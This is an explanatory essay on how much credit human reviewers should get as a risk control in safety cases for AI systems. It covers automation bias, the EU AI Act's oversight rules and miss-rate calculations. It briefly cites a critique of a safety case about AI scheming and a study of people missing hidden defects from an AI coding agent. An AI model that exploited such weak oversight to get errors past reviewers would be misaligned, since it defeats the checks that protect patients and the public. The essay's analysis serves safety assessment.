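# Counting human oversight as a mitigation in safety cases for AI systems

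## Safety cases and the place of a human reviewer in them

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, offshore platforms and railways in the United Kingdom have written safety cases for decades. Since about 2024, AI developers and government researchers have used the method for AI systems. Many of their arguments rely on human oversight, in which a person, called the reviewer here, checks the system's work. The reviewer might be a doctor who approves a recommendation or an engineer who reads code before it runs. Safety-case writers usually treat the reviewer as a way to reduce risk, and the amount of reduction they attribute to the reviewer is called the credit. They may base the credit on careful measurement or on no evidence.

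Whether a system is acceptably safe depends heavily on its setting. Dosing software could be acceptable on a ward where a pharmacist checks every prescription and unacceptable in an app that patients use alone at home, even if the code is identical. The safety argument is therefore partly about the people around the system. Staff leave, and those who stay get used to the tool, so a description of the reviewer that was accurate at launch may be wrong a year later. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, stress that a safety case should accompany a system from the start of its development until its retirement.

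### The parts of the argument

A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, a short guide from a British safety consultancy, gives examples such as "Unit testing is complete" and "Training materials have been reviewed". Evidence is what ultimately supports the claim, such as a test report or an incident log. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. A log of 10,000 successful tests supports a claim of safety only if the tests resembled real use, so the argument should give reasons to think they did.

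Every safety case must also make some assumptions. *Argument-based assurance cases*, guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, describes these as claims that the writer takes to be true without further backing. For example, the case for a hospital tool will probably assume that the hospital has electricity.

A defeater is a stated reason why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) distinguishes undercutting defeaters, which weaken the support for a claim, from rebutting defeaters, which are evidence that the claim is false. In one of its examples, a team relies on a checker to decide whether each software test passed, and the team's evidence that the checker works comes from the previous version of the software. If the requirements have changed since then, that evidence doesn't show how the checker handles the changed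 ones. This defeater is undercutting because it removes the team's grounds for saying the checker works without showing that the checker fails.

To judge evidence, Bloomfield and Rushby compare how likely it would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. They cite a measure that goes back to Kemeny and Oppenheim:

$$\frac{p - q}{p + q}$$

Here *p* is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and *q* is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A value near zero means the evidence would probably have turned up either way. Bloomfield and Rushby do not recommend putting numbers into the formula in most cases, but they think even an informal comparison is worth making.

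Safety engineers often draw the argument as a tree with the main claim at the top. One notation for this is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. In GSN, a claim is a "goal" in a rectangle, a reasoning step is a "strategy" in a parallelogram, and a reference to evidence is a "solution" in a circle. Assumptions go in ovals marked with an A. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines an assumption as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". It also provides a hollow diamond to mark a claim that still lacks a supporting argument.

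The other common notation is Adelard's Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE), which uses only the three elements in its name. Writers can leave out the argument element if the reasoning will be obvious to their readers. The choice of notation hardly matters for judging a human reviewer. Both notations make it easier to see which claims have supporting evidence, but neither makes a bad argument sound. The GSN standard warns that using the notation does not establish that an argument is true.

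### From rules to goals

The approach began in the British nuclear industry. After a fire at the Windscale site in 1957, Parliament passed the Nuclear Installations Act 1959, which introduced a licensing scheme. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016) write in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* that the Act also introduced a requirement to produce a safety case. Feakins and colleagues date the formal start to 1965, when Parliament revised the Act.

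Other industries followed, often after disasters. A 1976 chemical accident at Seveso in Italy led to laws on preventing major accidents. In 1988 an explosion destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and 167 people died. The public inquiry under Lord Cullen made 106 recommendations. Thompson and Taylor (2018), in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, note that the first was for operators to submit a safety case for each installation. Britain's railways came under safety case regulations in 1994, as privatisation split up the national network.

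These changes were part of a wider move in how Britain regulates risk. Under prescriptive rules, an operator shows that it has met the regulator's technical requirements. Under a goal-based regime, the regulator sets the goal and the operator has to demonstrate that its own way of reaching it works. This suits new technology, for which nobody has yet written good rules, but it leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever reads the case. Sujan and colleagues reviewed six UK industries and found that many lacked clear criteria for accepting a safety case, which put extra strain on understaffed regulators. When a safety case relies on a human reviewer and no rule fixes how much the human check is worth, the developer proposes a figure, and the regulator has to be capable of disputing it.

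### Paper safety

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. In the official inquiry report, *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it had missed the key dangers.

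Part of the trouble was that people already assumed the aircraft was safe. *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, Human Factors 101's commentary on the inquiry, describes this assumption as widely held and encouraged by the aircraft's past success. Analysis turned into documentation, at a cost of more than £3 million in consultancy fees. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) spoke of a culture of "paper safety" and listed the regime's shortcomings, including prior assumptions of safety and a lack of input from operators. A team can easily repeat both mistakes with a human reviewer. If it already believes that doctors catch errors, it has little reason to check whether they do, and it may never ask them.

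Haddon-Cave's review also recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", presumably so that their writers would focus on what could go wrong. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea.

A broader complaint is that nobody has shown that safety cases work. Sujan and colleagues found no empirical evidence that regulation with safety cases is more effective than regulation without them, and concluded that industries had adopted them because writing safety reasoning down seemed obviously better than leaving it implicit. A review of the British rules on major chemical hazards found no direct evidence that the rules had reduced the risk of accidents. Aircraft certification does not require safety cases, yet the industry has extremely low accident rates.

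Nancy Leveson, a prominent American critic of safety cases, suggested that pressure from the regulated companies had helped make this style of regulation popular. Wilkinson replied in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that compliance was neither cheap nor easy and made operators take much more responsibility for managing their risks. Sujan and colleagues also cite a study of the oil and gas sector in Australia and New Zealand, which found that the sector still accepted safety cases as the most effective approach, whatever the faults in practice.

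An industry's acceptance of safety cases is weak evidence that they work. The aviation comparison is also weak, since it shows only that an industry can be safe without them. A better test would take a long time because major accidents are so rare. The most convincing defence seems to be the modest one that writing down the reasoning lets other people challenge it. But this works only if the doubtful claims are written down too, and claims about people are often left out.

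### What a reviewer can do about a hazard

A hazard is a situation that could lead to harm. For a tool that recommends drug doses, one hazard is a recommendation large enough to injure the patient. A control, or mitigation, is anything in the design or operation of the system that makes the harm less likely or less severe. A software limit that blocks any dose above a fixed maximum is a control, and so is a clinician who has to approve each dose. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all the credited controls are taken into account.

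Roughly speaking, British practice accepts a residual risk if it is low enough to tolerate and reducing it further would cost grossly more than the reduction is worth. Overestimating the reviewer can therefore do a second kind of harm, by making other safeguards look unnecessary. If the clinician appears to remove nearly all the risk, the software limit appears to add very little, and the hospital can decline to pay for it. The patient then has less protection from the clinician than the safety case stated, and no software limit.

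People can oversee a system in several ways, and timing makes most of the difference:

- Under approval before action, nothing happens until the reviewer agrees. The clinician signs, and then a nurse gives the drug.
- Under live monitoring, the system acts by itself while the reviewer watches, with the power to stop it. Software might adjust an infusion pump while a nurse keeps an eye on the readings. Nobody asks the nurse for a decision at the moment of the error, so the nurse has to notice it, and in time.
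- In a later audit, someone such as a pharmacist goes through last month's doses. That cannot help a patient who has already had an overdose, though it may stop the same fault from hurting the next one.

If a safety case mentions only "human oversight", readers cannot tell which of these the writer means, and so cannot tell whether the reviewer could have prevented the harm.

All of these arrangements are vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or the lack of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. A clinician who has approved 500 sensible recommendations in a row may read the next one less carefully. A nurse watching a monitor may assume that a patient is fine because no alarm has sounded.

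Because reviewers adapt to the machine in this way, it makes little sense to argue that the software is safe and then add a human reviewer as an extra safeguard. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) takes a whole-system approach. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded: the argument weighs safety alongside other ethical concerns, combines social and technical analysis, and builds on established safety practice. Under this kind of approach, human oversight is part of the system being assessed, so the safety case needs an argument for the clinician's performance as well as the software's.

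### A dose tool and the clinician who approves

Take a hypothetical hospital that wants an AI tool to recommend doses of a blood thinner. A clinician sees each recommendation beside the patient's record, and approves or changes it before anyone gives the drug. A small safety case for the tool might run like this:

1. Main claim: the tool is acceptably safe for adult inpatients at this hospital, with a clinician approving each dose.
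2. Argument: the hospital has identified the hazards and has adequate controls for each of them.
3. Assumption: the list of hazards is complete.
4. Claim about one hazard: no more than 1 recommendation in 10,000 leads to a harmful overdose.
5. Supporting claim about the tool: it recommends a harmful overdose no more than once in 1,000 recommendations. The evidence is a comparison with expert doses for past patients.
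6. Supporting claim about the clinician: of those harmful recommendations, the clinician stops at least nine in ten. The evidence is a test in which the hospital placed known dosing errors among ordinary work and counted how many the clinicians caught.

Lines 5 and 6 together give line 4, because a tenth of 1 in 1,000 is 1 in 10,000. Line 6 is also the easiest line to leave out, and without it the argument will still look complete to a casual reader.

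In the weakest version, the hospital assumes without saying so that the clinician will catch bad recommendations. It describes the tool as "decision support", gives the evidence in line 5, and concludes that overdoses will be rare enough because a clinician makes the final decision. The document doesn't address how well clinicians spot bad recommendations. Even stating the assumption in a GSN oval marked "A" would be an improvement, because readers could then see it and object to it.

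Perhaps more often, the safety case lists the clinician as a control. A table of hazards has a row for "harmful overdose", with "clinician reviews all recommendations" beside it. The hospital can support this with a written policy and training records, but even if accurate, these establish only that the review takes place. Adelard's sample claim about training materials has the same limitation, since an inspector could easily confirm it without learning whether anyone would catch an overdose. Yet the hospital may lower the hazard from "high" to "medium" because of the review, without knowing how much the review reduces the risk. The same problem occurs outside hospitals. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), an outside critique of a safety case for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), found that the case's baseline of human oversight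 was "asserted, not demonstrated".

Line 6 treats the clinician's review as a claim with its own evidence, and only this version states a credit that anyone can test. The hospital commits to a miss rate of at most one in ten, where the miss rate is the share of harmful recommendations that get past the clinician. Whether real clinicians achieve that depends on things like their available time and their authority to refuse. If the test shows that they catch only six in ten, the miss rate is four in ten and the residual risk rises to 4 in 10,000, which makes line 4 false. The hospital then needs a better tool or another control.

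A claim this specific also makes it easier to recognise poor evidence. Suppose the hospital offers its approval records instead of a test, and they show that clinicians accepted 99% of recommendations. Careful clinicians would accept nearly everything from a tool that is rarely wrong, but so would clinicians who click "approve" without reading. If such a record is 90% likely when clinicians are careful and 85% likely when they aren't reading (both figures are invented), the Kemeny-Oppenheim measure is about 0.03, so the record barely supports the claim. The test with planted errors is much stronger evidence, because clinicians who weren't reading would fail it.

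The test has possible defeaters of its own. Perhaps the planted errors were tenfold overdoses that any clinician would notice, while the tool's real errors come from overlooking poor kidney function and produce doses that look normal. That would undercut line 6. Or a pharmacist might audit 20 harmful recommendations and find that clinicians had approved eight of them, which would come close to rebutting line 6. If the hospital had included the clinician only as an assumption or a row in a table, the same audit would not have contradicted anything the hospital had written about the clinician.

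## Nominal and effective human oversight

Human oversight is nominal when a person merely takes part in the process, and effective when that person can prevent harm. For example, a clinician's signature on every dose shows that the clinician took part, but not that they could have stopped a bad dose. Only effective oversight should count as a mitigation, so the writer of a safety case needs to know what makes oversight effective before estimating how much a reviewer reduces risk.

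### Four conditions

Much of the recent literature builds on a proposal that Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) made in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that reliably. They arrive at four conditions:

- Causal power: some action open to the reviewer would avert the harm.
- Epistemic access: the reviewer knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and pick that action.
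- Self-control: the reviewer can decide on the action and then carry it out.
- Fitting intentions: the reviewer wants to reduce the risk, and weighs it sensibly against other interests.

Sterz and colleagues claim that a reviewer is effective if and only if all four conditions hold. One way to test this is to remove one condition at a time from the clinician in the dosing example.

Suppose the clinician spots a tenfold overdose and clicks "reject", but the software sent the order to the infusion pump a minute ago. The clinician is alert, well informed and well meaning, and the patient still gets the overdose. Sterz and colleagues call a control like this a pseudo-option, and their example is a stop button that doesn't work. An auditor could easily miss the problem because the button is on the screen.

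If the button works but the patient's kidney results are hidden, the dose looks normal and the clinician approves it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar failure at Notre-Dame in Paris in 2019. The cathedral's fire detection system, which did not use AI, sent the monitoring office the message "fire" without an exact location. The staff had good intentions but did not know where the fire was. A guard climbed to the attic of the wrong building, and staff called the fire brigade more than 30 minutes after the first detection. The missing location was not the only problem, since the employee on duty was on the third day of the job and had to send a guard to look first.

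It is harder to describe an overseer who lacks only self-control. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. This person may have a stop button, good displays and the desire to prevent a crash, but someone who is daydreaming soon loses track of what the vehicles are doing, and so lacks knowledge as well as self-control. Distinguishing the two is still useful because the remedies differ. A better display would probably do little for boredom, while shorter shifts might help.

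Sterz and colleagues warn that holding reviewers accountable can backfire. Accountability may make them more attentive, but those who doubt they can justify an override may let the output stand. For example, a clinician who suspects that a dose is too high might approve it anyway because every rejection requires a written report. Designers have limited influence over reviewers' intentions, though *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on co-design workshops, suggests that more satisfying work could encourage the right ones.

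Harm follows in every case, so each condition looks necessary. It is less clear whether the four together are enough. The definitions require "sufficient" knowledge and power, so whenever a reviewer misses an overdose, one can conclude afterwards that the reviewer's knowledge wasn't sufficient. Sterz and colleagues defend this vagueness by arguing that different settings need different things. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and don't specify how much is enough.

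In a safety case, the four conditions are most useful as a source of defeaters. If any one is wholly absent, oversight should get no credit as a mitigation, however good the other three are. If all four are present to some degree, they still don't determine how much credit to give.

The conditions may also affect one another. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less causally linked to a drone crash and less knowledgeable. These results describe participants' feelings, not their performance. Still, a reviewer who can't change anything may have little reason to keep learning about the system.

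### From describing oversight to testing it

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) consider oversight effective to the extent that it makes harms less likely or less severe. This is almost exactly how a safety engineer would define a control. Their framework divides the overseer's job into monitoring and intervention.

For monitoring, they ask whether the right information is available, and whether the reviewer notices it and interprets it correctly. The kidney results could be missing from the system, sit in a tab that nobody opens, or be seen but misread. The patient gets the same overdose in each case, but the hospital would need a different fix for each. For intervention, they ask whether the reviewer is able to act and whether the action is feasible at that moment. A clinician might have the authority to suspend the tool but hesitate because doing so would leave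 the whole ward without dosing support.

They also stress that reviewers can introduce errors. The most demanding form of oversight they describe, synergy, requires the reviewer to correct wrong outputs and leave right ones alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 of 10,000 recommendations are harmful overdoses and a clinician stops nine of them. If the same clinician also turns one in 2,000 good recommendations into an overdose, about five are added to the one that was missed, for a total of about six. A hospital that counted only the overdoses the clinician stopped would claim a tenfold reduction in risk, when the true reduction was less than twofold.

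Gaube and colleagues turn their framework into a template for recording who monitors what, and with what authority. When they filled it in for a hiring system, they found that it could become unclear which of two designated overseers was responsible. A completed template only describes the oversight, though, and the people in it may not perform as described.

In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that look supervised although the reviewer cannot in practice judge independently. This can happen without anyone being dishonest, since a review that starts out thorough may turn into confirmation as people adapt to the tool and the organisation presses for speed. Kasneci and Kasneci want organisations to stop relying on the claim that a human is "in the loop" and instead test reviewing power, by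 examining whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence and authority to disagree, and whether the organisation protects them when they do.

The paper proposes several indicators: average review time, the share of seeded errors that reviewers detect, and how often reviewers override or escalate. Review time can show that a claimed review was impossible, such as eight seconds for a 40-page record, but a slow reviewer can still miss errors. A low override rate is as ambiguous as the hospital's 99% approval record. Only the detection of seeded errors comes close to measuring how often reviewers miss errors, and even then someone has to check that a detected error gets stopped. The paper is a perspective piece without new data, so it doesn't estimate how common fictional oversight is.

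### Stopping a system and redirecting it

Two reviewers can both have causal power and still be very different controls. Chiodo and colleagues classify such reviewers using computability theory, the study of what machines can compute. They model the AI as a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source called an oracle, in this case the human reviewer, and continue with the answer. The classification depends on whether the reviewer's answers can change the output, leaving aside emergency stops.

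In what they call trivial monitoring, the answers cannot. Write $T^f$ for the program $T$ with the reviewer $f$ attached. If the program would turn an input $x$ into the output $g(x)$, the reviewer can let that output through or halt the program:

$$T^f(x) \in \{g(x),\ \text{no output}\}$$

In an endpoint action, the program prepares some material $q(x)$, and the reviewer's single response to it becomes the result:

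$$T^f(x) = f(q(x))$$

In an involved interaction, the program consults the reviewer repeatedly, with no preset limit, and each answer can change what the program does next. Mathematicians would call the endpoint action a many-one reduction and the involved interaction a Turing reduction.

A clinician who can only accept or refuse the dose a tool recommends is a trivial monitor. One who chooses the final dose after seeing the tool's suggestions performs an endpoint action. The interaction is involved if the clinician can question a high dose, tell the tool that the kidney results are out of date, and get a new calculation.

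Letting a reviewer stop the system is a good control only where it is safe to have no output. A reviewer who can only stop a system that sets drug doses can prevent an overdose but can't supply the right dose, and a patient who needs a blood thinner and gets none may develop a clot. Stopping the system is easier than correcting it, however, because the reviewer has to recognise an error but doesn't necessarily have to be able to do the task as well as the machine.

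Effective oversight also takes time. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian. Chiodo and colleagues class the human driver as a trivial monitor, because the driver could brake or take the wheel but could not change the system's decisions in more complex ways. The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact and spent the next 4.1 seconds misclassifying them, at times as another vehicle or a bicycle. It first warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact, about human reaction time. The driver had been looking down and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the collision.

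An attentive driver might have braked even without a warning. But the job was to hover over the controls without touching them, and the car had already driven itself for 19 minutes. Having a person who could correct the misclassification would have been a different safeguard, though probably an impractical one at that speed.

How effective human oversight is depends on the reviewer's actual influence over the decision, not their formal role. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on credit scores from the German agency SCHUFA. When a lender relied heavily on such a score, the court treated the outcome as a "solely automated" decision, which EU data protection law restricts. Chiodo and colleagues interpret this as trivial monitoring that looked like an endpoint action, because the person at the lender considered only the score.

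They favour involved interaction because it gives the person the most chances to notice and correct a problem. They concede that it can tire people, hide superficial engagement, and make it hard to trace which human input led to which output. Its effect is also harder to measure for a safety case. If the clinician can only stop a recommendation, the hospital can measure the tool's error rate and the clinician's miss rate separately and combine them. If the clinician's answers shape the recommendation, the tool no longer has an error rate of its own, so the hospital has to test the two together.

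### The duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, including some used in hiring, education and migration. It divides responsibility for this oversight between the provider, who develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it.

Article 9 comes closest to requiring a safety case. In the text adopted in 2024, the provider has to manage risks throughout the system's life, reduce them through design as far as technically feasible, and add other controls for the risks that remain. The provider must then judge the residual risk acceptable. If that judgement relies on a reviewer, the provider needs at least a rough estimate of how much risk the reviewer removes, but the article gives no method for making one.

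Article 14 deals with oversight itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which carries the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The provider either builds the necessary measures into the system or identifies measures for the deployer to put in place. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do the overseeing must be able to:

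- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for problems;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

Laws rarely name a psychological bias, but the EU AI Act names automation bias, which it describes as a "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. The Act singles out systems that make recommendations for human decisions. Sterz and colleagues find it odd that the Act mentions this bias, since fatigue, low motivation and many other biases also affect reviewers.

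For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, Article 14 also requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

Article 26 requires the deployer to take measures to ensure that it uses the system according to the provider's instructions (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 26*). Under its second paragraph, the deployer also has duties concerning the competence, training, authority and support of the people who oversee the system (*EU AI Act human oversight*). These duties matter because a provider that supplies a stop button can't authorize a hospital's nurses to press it.

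None of these duties applies yet. The general start date was 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The legislators cited delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the part of the Act that contains all three articles will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in regulated products. The Commission's page shows no change to the wording of Article 14.

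### Compliance as evidence

Sterz and colleagues compared Article 14 with their four conditions and found a fair match. The abilities to override and stop the system correspond to causal power and self-control, and understanding the system corresponds to epistemic access. Fitting intentions have little direct equivalent, because the law concerns conduct. Article 14's list also mentions the system's output but not its input. So even if a provider and a deployer meet all of these oversight duties, a clinician could interpret a recommended dose correctly, in the Act's sense, without knowing that the tool had used old kidney results.

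There is a larger gap between enabling people to do something and their actually doing it. A reviewer can know about automation bias and still give in to it. Johann Laux, who researches oversight law at Oxford, said on an Oxford Internet Institute podcast that an organisation could hand its reviewer two sheets of paper explaining that bias and errors are bad, then count the instruction requirement as met. To find out whether the instructions worked, it would have to test the reviewer afterwards, which Laux acknowledged is slow and costly.

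Once the EU publishes the missing standards in its Official Journal, providers who follow them will be presumed to comply with the Act, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains. Compliance could be good evidence of a low miss rate if the standards require seeded tests, but not if they require only a training certificate. The presumption isn't conclusive, and Sterz and colleagues expect courts to examine whether the oversight in a disputed case was effective, whatever standard the provider followed.

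As the text stands, compliance is reasonable evidence that a reviewer has a way to intervene and permission to use it, but weak evidence of how many errors the reviewer will catch.

### Requiring oversight that may not work

Ben Green's 2022 paper *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* goes further and argues that such requirements can do harm. Green examined 41 policy documents and found little evidence that people can do the checking these policies expect of them. According to Chiodo and colleagues' summary, Green argues that the policies also legitimise flawed algorithms and protect vendors and agencies from accountability. For example, a welfare agency whose fraud-detection tool wrongly flags thousands of people could respond to criticism by saying that a human makes every final decision, whereas without a reviewer it might have to withdraw the tool.

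This worry has some support. Laux said on the Oxford Internet Institute podcast that, in empirical studies, people tend to trust an AI system more when told that a human is in the loop. That trust is misplaced if the human is ineffective.

Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one at all and produce empirical evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the case and decide whether to approve it. This is close to treating the reviewer's effectiveness as a claim that needs its own evidence. But nobody can fully measure how reviewers will behave with a tool until they have worked with it for months. A trial with deliberately inserted errors could give a first estimate, which the agency would have to check once the tool was in use.

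Green and the AI Act differ most over what should happen when the evidence is missing. Under Green's proposal the agency cannot use the tool, whereas the Act allows it with a reviewer whose miss rate nobody has measured. Green's default seems better where the reviewer is the main protection against serious harm. But a legal duty can help produce effective reviewers, since without one, some deployers would give their staff neither training nor authority.

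There are also reasons to require a human besides catching errors. One is contestability, which EU data protection law supports by giving people subject to certain automated decisions a right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the outcome. Another is dignity, since many people think it degrading for a machine to refuse someone a job or a visa without any human having considered the case. A third is accountability. Ali Shah of the consultancy Accenture argued on the same podcast that having somebody answerable for a decision is central to how people rely on businesses and on one another.

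These are good reasons for a duty, but they don't excuse a nominal reviewer. An appeal to someone who can't change the decision is worthless, and a clerk who approves everything unread shows the applicant little respect. Accountability can also go wrong if the named person simply takes the blame. Even at their strongest, these reasons are not evidence of risk reduction that a safety case could count. A lender may owe a rejected applicant a conversation with someone who can reopen the file, even if that person finds few of the tool's mistakes. But the lender would have to measure how many mistakes that person finds before crediting them with reducing errors.

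## Calculating how much risk a reviewer removes

In the dosing example, the hospital's safety case uses a single estimate, that the clinician stops nine in ten harmful recommendations. The clinician could fail to stop one by never opening it, by reading it without seeing the error, or by seeing the error after a nurse has given the drug. Estimating how often each failure happens makes the overall estimate easier to check, and sometimes shows that it is unachievable.

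### Coverage, detection and intervention

- Coverage is the share of harmful outputs that a reviewer looks at.
- Detection is the share of those in which the reviewer notices the error.
- Intervention is the share of noticed errors that the reviewer stops in time.

Multiplying the three gives the share of harmful outputs that the reviewer stops. The rest is the miss rate:

$$\text{miss rate} = 1 - (\text{coverage} \times \text{detection} \times \text{intervention})$$

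The risk reduction factor is one divided by the miss rate, so a factor of 10 means one harmful output in ten gets through. Each of the three shares is a share of what the previous step left, so multiplying them doesn't assume that they are independent.

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs a month and 50 of them are harmful. With coverage of 0.8, reviewers look at 40 of the 50. With detection of 0.7, they notice 28, and with intervention of 0.95, they stop about 27. The other 23 get through even though each of the three shares is at least 0.7, so the miss rate is 0.47 and the risk reduction factor is about 2.1.

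To reduce risk by a factor of 10, the shares for coverage, detection and intervention would have to multiply to at least 0.9. This is impossible with coverage at 0.8, because even perfect detection and intervention would reduce risk only by a factor of 5. If reviewers looked at everything and intervention stayed at 0.95, they would have to notice about 95% of the errors.

Nuclear engineers have long made similar calculations. Swain and Guttmann's draft handbook for the US nuclear regulator, *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980), gives the hypothetical example of a technician who forgets to put a backup generator back online once in 100 tests. An inspector misses the error one time in ten, so the generator stays offline after one test in 1,000. Swain and Guttmann separately estimate how often people skip a check altogether, which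 is a question of coverage.

When software chooses what a reviewer looks at, coverage depends on the software. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for the US food assistance programme. In the base case, AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect and staff correct 80% of the real errors it flags, so together they fix 64% of the detectable errors. When staff reviewed only flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target whichever figure was lowered to 60%. When staff also did ordinary reviews, 24 or 25 reached it, partly because those reviews can find errors that the AI doesn't flag.

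### Figures that do not measure detection

Organisations often already know their reviewers' overall accuracy and how often reviewers agree with the system or override it. When errors are rare, these figures are a poor guide to how well reviewers detect them. The table compares three invented reviewers who each handle all 10,000 outputs, including the 50 harmful ones.

| Reviewer | Harmful outputs rejected | Good outputs rejected | Overall accuracy | Agreement rate | Override rate | Detection |
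|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything unread | 0 | 0 | 99.5% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Reads carefully | 45 | 355 | 96.4% | 96% | 4% | 90% |
| Rejects 4% at random | 2 | 398 | 95.5% | 96% | 4% | 4% |

The reviewer who reads nothing has the highest accuracy, because nearly all the outputs are good. The careful reviewer and the random one have the same agreement and override rates. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean oversight is good, and recommends looking at individual cases as well.

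An override rate can still disprove a claim about how many errors a reviewer catches. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns AI that writes and tests software, suggests comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. If the system makes 50 harmful errors and the reviewer overrides it only 10 times, the reviewer can't have caught more than 20% of the errors, even if every override was correct.

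Reviewers' confidence isn't much help either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an AI coding agent. Their confidence was about the same on every task, but their success at detecting defects varied a lot. The participants tested the code, but not in ways that would have revealed a hidden defect.

A better source is a log like the one *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes for AI companies. For each AI-generated output, the company would record whether a human reviewed it and whether anyone found defects in it, either during the review or later. Dividing the defects found in review by all known defects in the reviewed outputs estimates the detection rate. This estimate will probably be too high, because the log omits defects that nobody finds.

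### Limited hours and false alarms

Suppose the reviewers of those 10,000 outputs have 400 hours a month between them and spend three minutes on each output. They can review 8,000, which is where the coverage of 0.8 comes from. If the system's output grows and the team doesn't, coverage falls:

| Outputs a month | Coverage | Harmful outputs | Stopped | Get through | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
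| 10,000 | 0.8 | 50 | 27 | 23 | 2.1 |
| 20,000 | 0.4 | 100 | 27 | 73 | 1.4 |
| 40,000 | 0.2 | 200 | 27 | 173 | 1.2 |

The team stops the same number each month, so all the additional harm gets through. If reviewers instead read faster to keep up, coverage holds steady but detection falls. This is harder to spot because the reviews still appear in the records.

False alarms take up the same hours. Let $H$ be the total reviewing time, $N$ the number of outputs, $t$ the time to read one, $s$ the share that make a reviewer suspicious, and $f$ the time to follow up a suspicion. If reviewers choose outputs at random, then

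$$\text{coverage} = \min\left(1,\ \frac{H}{N(t + sf)}\right)$$

If one output in 20 makes a reviewer suspicious and each suspicion takes 30 minutes to resolve, the average time per output rises from 3 minutes to 4.5. Coverage of the original 10,000 outputs drops to 0.53, and the risk reduction factor drops to about 1.5. Only about 7% of the suspicions are correct, because harmful outputs are rare.

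Telling reviewers to be more suspicious could mean they stop fewer harmful outputs. Suppose detection rises from 0.7 to 0.9, but three outputs in 20 now need following up. The extra work reduces coverage to 0.32, and the team stops about 14 harmful outputs a month instead of 18, even though a test that measured only detection would show an improvement.

A system's accuracy does not determine how much human review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its outputs and the other 29.6%. For 10,000 outputs, that would be a difference of 960 reviews.

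### Adding a second reviewer

Two reviewers' miss rates can be multiplied only if the second reviewer is just as likely to catch the harmful outputs that the first one missed as any others. In that case, two reviewers who each miss one harmful output in ten have a joint miss rate of 0.01, which is a risk reduction factor of 100.

Swain and Guttmann's handbook, published in final form in 1983, offers a correction for cases where the reviewers' failures aren't independent. Their method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), has five levels of dependence between one person's failure and the next. Yang and Park (2026) give the formulas in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*. Here $k$ is the second reviewer's miss rate when the two are independent, and the last three columns assume that both reviewers have a miss rate of 0.1.

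| Dependence | Second reviewer's miss rate after the first has missed | Value if $k = 0.1$ | Joint miss rate | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $k$ | 0.1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Low | $(1 + 19k)/20$ | 0.145 | 0.0145 | 69 |
| Moderate | $(1 + 6k)/7$ | 0.229 | 0.023 | 44 |
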